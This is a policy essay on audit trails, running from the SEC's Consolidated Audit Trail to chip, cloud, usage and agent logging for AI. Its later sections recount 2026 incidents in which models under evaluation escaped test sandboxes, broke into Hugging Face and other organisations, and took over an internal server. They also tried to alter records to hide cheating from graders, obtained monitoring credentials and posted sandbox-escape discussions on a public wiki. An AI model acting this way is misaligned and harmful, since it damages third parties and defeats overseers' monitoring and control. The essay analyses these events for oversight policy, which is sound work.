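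In July 2012 the SEC voted three to two to require a Consolidated Audit Trail. The order required the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises brokers, to design and pay for the system. If a customer asks a broker to buy 100 shares, the broker records the order and its time. If the broker sends the order to an exchange, both record that step, and the exchange records the sale. The broker and the exchange submit their records by the next morning. A central system joins them into one history and flags any order that a broker reports sending but no exchange reports receiving. The trail therefore includes a form of cross-matching, and it applies to firms that need a licence to trade.

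### What the trail has achieved, and how long it took

The exchanges and FINRA missed the first deadline for a plan, and the SEC did not approve one until November 2016. The exchanges were due to start reporting a year later but began in November 2018. They then replaced the contractor with FINRA. Brokers began to report in June 2020, ten years after the crash, and the last requirements on customer information took effect in 2024. The companies that had to build the system had little reason to hurry, because it would be used to monitor them.

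Once the trail worked, the SEC could use it to answer questions that used to require letters to hundreds of firms. When small investors drove up the price of GameStop shares in January 2021, SEC staff could count the accounts trading the stock each day, which rose from under 10,000 at the start of the month to nearly 900,000 on 27 January. Staff still took until October to publish their report, longer than the flash crash report had taken, because collecting records is only part of explaining an event.

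The SEC has also used the trail to find misconduct. In December 2022 it charged two men with trading just ahead of a large investment firm's orders, a scheme it said had made $47 million. It credited the trail with uncovering the pattern, since each trade looked ordinary by itself. This is better evidence that records are useful than most of the figures on bank reports, because the SEC started from the data and found people it was not already looking for.

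### Names, costs and what the trail leaves out

The trail was originally meant to hold customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and addresses. Brokers and some politicians objected that a database of nearly every American investor would attract hackers, and Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, opposed such broad monitoring of people not suspected of wrongdoing. In 2020 the SEC replaced the social security numbers and full birth dates with a coded identifier. In February 2025 it stopped requiring most individual customers' names, addresses and birth years too. Investigators can still use the code to follow one person's orders across brokers, but they have to ask a broker who the person is.

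This is a sensible compromise if investigators need names in only a small share of cases. The fear of leaks is also reasonable. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's inspector general found that FinCEN did not meet several requirements for protecting the bank reports, which do contain names.

The trail costs far more than its planners expected. In 2016 they estimated that running the central system would cost $37 million to $55 million a year, but the annual budget has since passed $200 million. Much of the cost comes from storing and processing hundreds of billions of records a day. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that divided the bill between exchanges and brokers and let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court struck down the plan in July 2025, finding that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass on their share and had relied on an outdated economic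 analysis.

At the start of 2026 the trail was still running, but its long-term funding was in doubt and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had promised a comprehensive review of it. Its history suggests that legislators who order a universal log should settle who pays for it and which personal data it will contain before anyone starts building it.

It also covers only shares and share options. The order that the 2010 report blamed for setting off the crash was for futures, which a different agency regulates. Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, later admitted trying to move futures prices by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. American prosecutors charged him in 2015 with contributing to the crash, though how much he contributed is disputed. The futures exchange had his orders on file all along and had questioned him about some of them. If the same crash happened today, the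 SEC would see every resulting share trade by the next day but would still have to ask for the futures records separately.

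## Which records AI deployment leaves and who could cross-check them

A request to an AI model, like a share order, can pass through several companies. When a customer asks a bank's AI assistant about a mortgage, the bank receives the question, the developer's model answers it on servers that may belong to a cloud company, and a property website may supply a valuation. Any of these companies could keep a record. As with tax invoices, a second record is useful only if the company holding it has no reason to agree with the first on a false version.

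### Chips that log what they train

The earliest of these records would come from the training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the firmware of AI chips (their built-in software) save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory at random moments and record the copy's hash. The chips' owner would keep a transcript of each run, including the training data, settings and intermediate versions. An inspector who found a hash on a chip would ask for the matching transcript, and the inspector and owner would check that training from it leads to those weights. Shavit thinks it is plausible, though not proven, that a company could not fake a transcript that passed this check.

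An inspector could probably catch a violation by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a law forbids runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips carries out a run of twice that size. The illegal second half would keep about 3,900 chips busy for a month. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will hold at least one by the end of the month. A chip picked at random then has a 3.7 per cent chance of holding evidence, and an inspector who checks *n* chips catches the company with probability 1 − (1 − 0.037)ⁿ. Checking 62 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

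Shavit also estimates that looking for a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, among ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

This check is strong and requires little inspection, but the design is still a proposal with serious gaps. Firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and governments may not know where they are. Smaller training runs are also much harder to find. To catch one the size of GPT-3, inspectors would have to check about 24,000 of the same 100,000 chips each year.

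The scheme also needs a second record of who owns the chips, or a company could train on chips it never declared. Chipmakers could supply this from their sales records. They have little reason to hide ordinary sales, but they have an incentive to ask few questions when a buyer might be a smuggler.

### Cloud companies and their bills

A developer that rents its chips also leaves records with the cloud company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and keep records about them. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the government would also have learned when foreigners trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In 2026 AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed.

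The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This would probably produce few reports, because a cloud company that reports a good customer may lose its business. Banks, by contrast, sent too many reports because they faced heavy fines.

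Since 19 November 2026, the department has required data centres to have a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, says the rule should stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. To comply, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers. But the rule depends on where a customer is based, not on what it trains, so it doesn't check American developers.

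Cloud bills could be used, to some extent, to check a developer's count of its training operations. The laws of California, New York and Illinois apply above 10²⁶ training operations, and each developer works out its own total. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a customer billed for 30 million chip-hours performed at most 1.1 × 10²⁶. The figure for one training run could be far lower, because chips rarely work at full speed and the customer may have used some of them for experiments or for serving an older model. A bill is therefore poor evidence of how large a declared run was, but a developer that had declared no large run would have to explain such a bill.

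A cloud company wants to charge an AI developer for every hour of computing, and the developer wants to pay for as few hours as possible, but neither gains by reporting those hours to a regulator. Some cloud companies also have a stake in their customers' success. Amazon and Google, for instance, sell computing power to Anthropic and own shares in it.

### The developer's usage log and the bank's

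Developers that sell access to a model already log its use to bill customers and detect abuse. In 2025, OpenAI kept business customers' requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days by default. The customer can keep its own copy, so the bank's conversations may exist in two places.

Billing records can help check whether the bank's log is complete. Suppose the bank records eight conversations of 2,000 tokens each, but the developer bills it for 18,000 tokens. The extra 2,000 suggest that a conversation is missing from the log. The developer wants the total to be high and the bank wants it to be low, which is the closest equivalent in AI to the opposed interests of a buyer and seller under VAT. However, billing checks only the quantity of text. Neither company earns more by accurately recording what the assistant said, and both might prefer no record of bad advice. If the bank pays a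 flat monthly fee, the bill can't be used to check quantity either.

The parties' interests can also change after something goes wrong. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system whose doctors use an AI assistant to draft notes of patients' visits. Months later, the health system's safety staff notice that doctors have been slow to follow up abnormal test results. The vendor may know which version of the assistant was running, while the patients' records may show whether the doctors edited its drafts. The vendor would like to blame careless doctors and the health system would like to blame the software, so each now has a reason to challenge the other's account. But neither had that reason when they decided what to record. A law requiring both to keep logs from the start would solve this problem.

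### What the EU will require, and from when

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people recognise dangerous situations and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

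Two other articles set out who must keep the logs. Article 19 applies to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider must keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Each company has to keep only the logs it controls.

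None of this applies yet. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the delay, citing late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The logging duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

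Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The mortgage assistant might never need a log under the Act. If it only explains the bank's products, it is probably not high-risk. If it estimates what a customer can afford, it may count as assessing creditworthiness, but it would still be exempt if the bank launched it in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design.

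Even when the duties apply, they will not produce tamper-evident logs of frontier models. They cover high-risk uses, so a developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research has nothing to log under these articles. Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or copies held by outsiders, and a company that edited its own log might leave no sign of it. Companies may also delete logs too soon. They must keep them for at least six months, but the EU's AI Office, which supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, can impose a fine up to five years after a breach. The 2026 regulation lets the office order a company to retain data, but this does not help if the company has already deleted it.

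Technical standards may eventually make the logs more secure. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a European draft from May 2026, includes a clause on log protection and privacy. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that a related international standard had reached its final draft, but that neither standard was finished. Article 12 does not require logs to follow recognised standards or common specifications, although Sharif's proposed agent log format states that it already does. Companies can usually choose another way to comply.

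*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from poor human oversight. In the hospital example, a log of the assistant's drafts would not show whether the doctor had read them. This is a good point, though monitoring employees more closely would create a privacy problem.

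### Agents and the websites they use

An AI agent leaves traces outside the companies that built and deployed it, because it uses other people's websites and tools. Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for agents in 2024. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which Chan wrote with another group, added ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person or company. A website could then record both which software made a visit and who was answerable for it.

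Sharif's format shows how the two sides could compare records. When an agent calls a tool, its log includes a hash of the information it sent and a hash of the tool's reply. If the property website kept matching hashes, the bank could not secretly change or delete its own entry about the valuation. The format also logs each task that one agent hands to another, so comparing the two agents' logs could confirm the handover. But the format covers only the agent's records, so the website would need a reason to keep its own.

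Payments provide such a reason. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a customer digitally signs a statement of what an agent may buy. If the customer allows the agent to spend $50 and a shop charges $80, the customer wants a refund and the shop wants to keep the sale, so both have a reason to save the signed statement. Banks and card companies also need evidence to settle disputes. Such receipts are probably the most promising second record of what agents do, but they cover only purchases, and an agent can do a great deal of harm without buying anything.

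Developers may also prefer not to identify their agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that it disguised its shopping agent as an ordinary web browser. Perplexity argued that an agent should have the same access as the person it works for. A website that blocks agents gives developers a reason to hide them. Websites that want reliable records may have to offer identified agents better access than anonymous ones.

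The table compares the five kinds of record.

| Layer and status in 2026 | Who records | Who could hold a second record | Are their interests opposed? | How they could collude or drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and training runs; proposed | Chip firmware and the chips' owner | Chipmaker, from its sales | Weakly; the chipmaker wants to keep its customer | Chipmaker weakens the firmware; owner uses undeclared chips |
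| Cloud computing; bills exist, general identity checks only proposed | Cloud company | Developer that rents the chips | Yes over the price, no over what a regulator learns | Cloud company owns shares in the developer; developer builds its own data centre |
| Model usage; logs exist | Developer | Deployer, such as the bank | Yes over the number of tokens; over content, mostly after harm | Both delete the text; deployer switches to downloaded weights |
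| Agent activity; logs exist, a common format and identifiers are proposed | Deployer or the agent's user | Other agents' operators | Only if they dispute who did what | One company runs both agents; user removes the identifier |
| Website and tool receipts; payment records exist, general receipts are proposed | Website or tool operator | Deployer or the agent's user | Often in a sale, rarely otherwise | Agent poses as a person; operator keeps nothing |

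### Where there is no second party

A developer that uses its own model internally is both supplier and customer, so it sends no bill and doesn't need to agree with anyone else about what happened. If it rents its servers, the cloud company knows how much computing the developer used, but may not be able to tell internal research from serving the public. Shavit suggests that chips could save copies of a model's weights during use as well as during training. This might reveal that a company was running an undeclared model, but it would not show what staff asked it to do.

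Companies that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, have no cloud bill either. Google also designs some of its own AI chips, though other companies manufacture them and could report how many they delivered. An electricity supplier could show that a data centre was busy, but not what it was doing. These gaps overlap at the largest developers, which can train an unreleased model and use it for months on their own hardware. Legislators would have to create the second record for these developers, for instance by having an outside auditor run the logging software or by placing evaluators inside the company.

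Published weights are the hardest case. A government would have to police people's computers to enforce rules on models they run at home, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Records may still exist when the user needs something from outside. For example, someone who designs a pathogen at home may have to order DNA, and the supplier can check the order and keep a copy. An attack on a computer network may leave traces on the victim's machines, though these may not identify the attacker.

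Large open models often need more computing power than a home computer has, so many users rent it. The cloud company can identify the customer but may never see the conversations. This is a reason for governments to require identity checks for very large rentals even if they don't regulate downloads.

### Private conversations and company secrets

The full text of people's conversations with AI includes their medical worries, legal problems and business plans. Logging only metadata, such as times and the names of tools, exposes less, but someone reading the log could still infer a good deal about a user from weekly calls to a cancer clinic's booking system.

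Hashing also gives weak protection to data with few possible values. If an agent sends a five-digit American postcode to a weather service and logs its hash, anyone who obtains the log can hash all 100,000 possible codes and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the postcode before hashing prevents this, but the weather service needs the same number for its hash to match the agent's, so the two parties have to share a secret for each request.

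Some businesses sign a zero-retention contract, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. A law firm or hospital may have good reason to insist on one. But the contract removes the developer's copy, and since Article 19 of the AI Act covers only logs under the provider's control, the customer's copy could be the only record of a conversation. As a compromise, the developer could keep a token count and a protected hash of each answer, but no text. An investigator could then check whether the customer had altered a transcript, although the developer could not search old conversations for misuse.

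A promise to delete records is less reliable than not creating them. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers sought them as evidence in copyright cases. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. The order affected a great many people unconnected to the lawsuit, but not customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. In November the judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a higher judge upheld that order in January 2026.

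Governments want such records too. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Investigators already knew about two of a suspect's prompts and wanted OpenAI to identify the account. A request like this concerns one person and needs a judge's approval. Searching everyone's conversations for suspicious ones is much more intrusive, and it used to be impractical because officials could not read them all. AI can now read them, so the software that would make a universal log useful to investigators would also make it useful for mass surveillance.

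To reduce this risk, one organisation could hold users' identities and another their activity, with a court order needed to link them, much as investigators using the Consolidated Audit Trail now have to ask a broker for a customer's name. Officials' own searches could go into a tamper-evident log that an outside body checks, which would make them harder to hide. The EU's 2026 regulation allows the AI Office to use the information it collects under its new inspection powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. But a legislature can repeal such limits, and it would then control an existing database. It is therefore probably safer to keep full text only briefly, unless it relates to a suspected harm, than to keep everything under strict rules.

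Privacy is a much weaker objection to recording how developers train models and use them internally, because those records need not contain the public's conversations. Companies' main concern about these records is secrecy. Shavit's design would let inspectors work mostly with hashes and check the training transcripts without seeing the underlying data. Companies could also send chips, with the storage removed, to a neutral site instead of admitting inspectors to their data centres. Legislators could therefore require these records without first deciding how much of the public's AI use to log.

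## What the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about both approaches

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training and testing models, when the developer often holds the only full record. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three other organisations. Both companies had detailed logs, and neither had needed anyone's approval to run the tests.

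### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was running two models through a hacking test called ExploitGym to measure what they could do, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The models were not supposed to have internet access. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, AI agents in training runs had found a way onto the internet by 26 May through an internal server that supplied them with software, and they were also leaving each other messages on that server. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were exchanging messages. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop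 the run. On 5 July, after the server had failed, investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents got back onto the internet the next day.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems to look for answers to the test, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe.

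On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, about agents attacking the company's own systems. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access. The earlier warnings became widely known in late August, through reports such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

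The two companies identified the culprit by comparing their records. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. As the victim, it had strong reason to keep accurate records and check them against someone else's. But a victim can supply such records only after the harm has happened, and only if it notices the attack.

OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide cheating from the software that graded them, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. On 19 July, however, agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. DigiNotar lost much of its evidence because an intruder could reach its logs. AI developers now have to keep their logs out of reach of their own models as well as intruders.

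Some of the evidence was public all along. From 24 May, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted on DSEWiki, a dormant German site for programmers. A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison shows that a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam, and that agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Outside researchers reported on 4 September that they had found 18,000 messages, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The moderator had seen the posts three months earlier but could not have known how much they mattered.

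### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company examined 141,006 test runs and had identified all three intrusions by the next day. The earliest dated from April. An outside firm, Irregular, had provided the test environment, which was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding, although Claude's instructions said it had no access.

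In the most serious case, the model got into a real company's database containing several hundred rows of customer or other live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic therefore needed about a day to find evidence that had been in its files for up to three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. Sampling is likely to miss incidents that appear in so few transcripts. The three intrusions involved six runs, so a random 1 per cent sample would have had a 6 per cent chance of including any of them, and a 10 per cent sample would have missed them all more than half the time.

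The first search also missed a case. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to look for tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Staff found the transcripts in August, about seven months after the intrusion, and only because they were gathering material for an independent review that METR was preparing. Anthropic disclosed the intrusion in the autumn in a much longer assessment.

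Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 190,000 working days to review the flagged ones, so the search was possible only because software could do most of the reading.

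Anthropic also revised its explanation in the autumn assessment. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, largely because Claude kept calling the real internet a simulation in its written reasoning. Researchers later restarted the models from points in the logs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, usually carried on even when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

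The reruns also undermined one reassuring finding. Anthropic had reported in July that its newest model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. When researchers restarted that model from the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. An investigator with only the log would have thought the model safer than it was. A law on audit trails should therefore require developers to keep both the log and the version of the model involved in an incident.

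### How long the records waited

The table lists the main cases by the date of the earliest record, including an espionage campaign from 2025.

| Event | Record made | Record first read | Public disclosure | What prompted the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | Anthropic's monitoring of customers |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January 2026 | August 2026 or soon after | Autumn 2026 | Gathering transcripts for METR |
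| Anthropic's first three intrusions | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Agents' posts on DSEWiki | From 24 May | 2 June, as spam | 4 September | Moderator's clean-up, then outside research |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet | 26 May | Around 26 May, in part | Late August | Staff noticed odd activity |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal server | From 26 June | 27 June and 5 July | Late August | Security alarm, then a server failure |
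| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July at Hugging Face; 19–20 July at OpenAI | 16 July by the victim; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face's security team; a separate alarm at OpenAI |
| OpenAI training run reaches the internet | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 26 September | Automatic monitoring |

Anthropic did not read its records until a competitor's disclosure. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had read some of the evidence in May and June but misjudged it. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages even after the server failed. A duty to read logs would have helped Anthropic much more than OpenAI, which needed a clear rule about when to stop a test. The legal deadlines for incident reports would not have shortened either delay, because they start only when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to suspect one.

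More disclosures followed within weeks. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests. Willison (2026) noted the next day that OpenAI had described two further incidents at outside testers, one at AISI and one at Irregular. Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked an outside system during testing, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement led others to look for similar incidents, though only Anthropic has said so.

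### The espionage campaign of 2025

Usage logs have worked better against outsiders who misuse a released model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and over the next ten days worked out its extent, banned accounts as it identified them and warned victims.

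Ten days is fast compared with the years Danske Bank took to close its suspicious accounts. Anthropic could read the logs and cut off the users without asking a court or another company. But some of the break-ins had already succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, so a similar group could do a lot in ten days. A ban also does little to stop a state-backed group, since it can open new accounts or download another model. Anthropic published few technical details that would let outsiders check its claims.

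Approval before release might not have prevented the campaign. The attackers presented their requests as legitimate security work, and defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. A certifier could have refused to approve the model because of its hacking ability alone, but that would also have kept it from defenders.

### Whether approval at an earlier stage would have helped

A rule that applied only at public release would not have prevented the intrusions of 2026. OpenAI's prototype was never going to be released, and Anthropic's cases arose in hacking tests of the kind it runs before release, which are much like those a certifier would require. AISI's incident shows that a government examiner can cause the same kind of harm. A law that required more testing without controlling how examiners run the tests could therefore make such accidents more common.

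*Certified Safe* would start earlier, with a security review before training. Such a review would probably have prevented Anthropic's intrusions if it had covered outside testers, because it is fairly simple to check whether a test environment is connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all four cases arose in one partner's tests, and describes them as a failure of the evaluation supply chain. That explains how the models got onto the internet better than it explains what they did there. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that their systems are isolated, and to confirm that each task can be solved.

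An early review would have been less likely to stop OpenAI's agents, which used previously unknown flaws in another company's software. It might still have reduced the danger by removing impossible tasks. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

An outside authority's best opportunity to intervene came between 5 and 7 July, after OpenAI had found that agents controlled its server. If the company had needed permission to restart the tests, the authority would have had to decide whether the repairs were good enough. It might have decided wrongly, as the FAA did when it let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. But it would have been examining a specific failure, which is easier than predicting a new one.

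The incidents are also evidence against relying on tests of a model's behaviour. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious. It had never tested models with a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. In a simulated version built afterwards, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A certifier could now use that test, but only because the logs of the real intrusions showed what to test for.

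OpenAI's next incident was a more direct test of approval during training. On 20 September an agent in a training run got onto the internet through a gap in the company's network filters. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run, but it "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to a company statement in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An examiner who only read the safety case could have approved it. To find the mistake, the examiner would have had to attack the network or have experts do so.

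Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. A legislature could turn this into certification by letting an outside body reject the documentation. In November, OpenAI began a voluntary pilot in which four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Embedded assessors like these could at least test the assumptions in a developer's safety documentation.

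### Live monitoring and a faster halt

Both companies have since moved from reviewing logs afterwards to monitoring models as they work. Anthropic built software that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In tests on the earlier incidents, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But new monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning misled them into treating the internet as simulated. Using AI to review millions of logs therefore doesn't ensure that false accounts in them are caught.

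Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older monitoring did not cover every use of models with tools. By November, the company said it monitored all such internal uses (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026)). It also changed its response to alarms. In August, after OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, Fortune (2026) reported that monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff must then pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

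OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but the company designed the system after learning what had happened. The new rule on pausing may matter more, because staff who received a real alarm on 27 June let the test continue.

The September incident showed that detection had improved more than control. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

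OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central halt system that connects to every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails. The system would have removed most of the two and a half hours in September if someone had quickly decided to intervene. It would have made no difference on 27 June, because the 35 seconds begin only once someone decides to stop the model.
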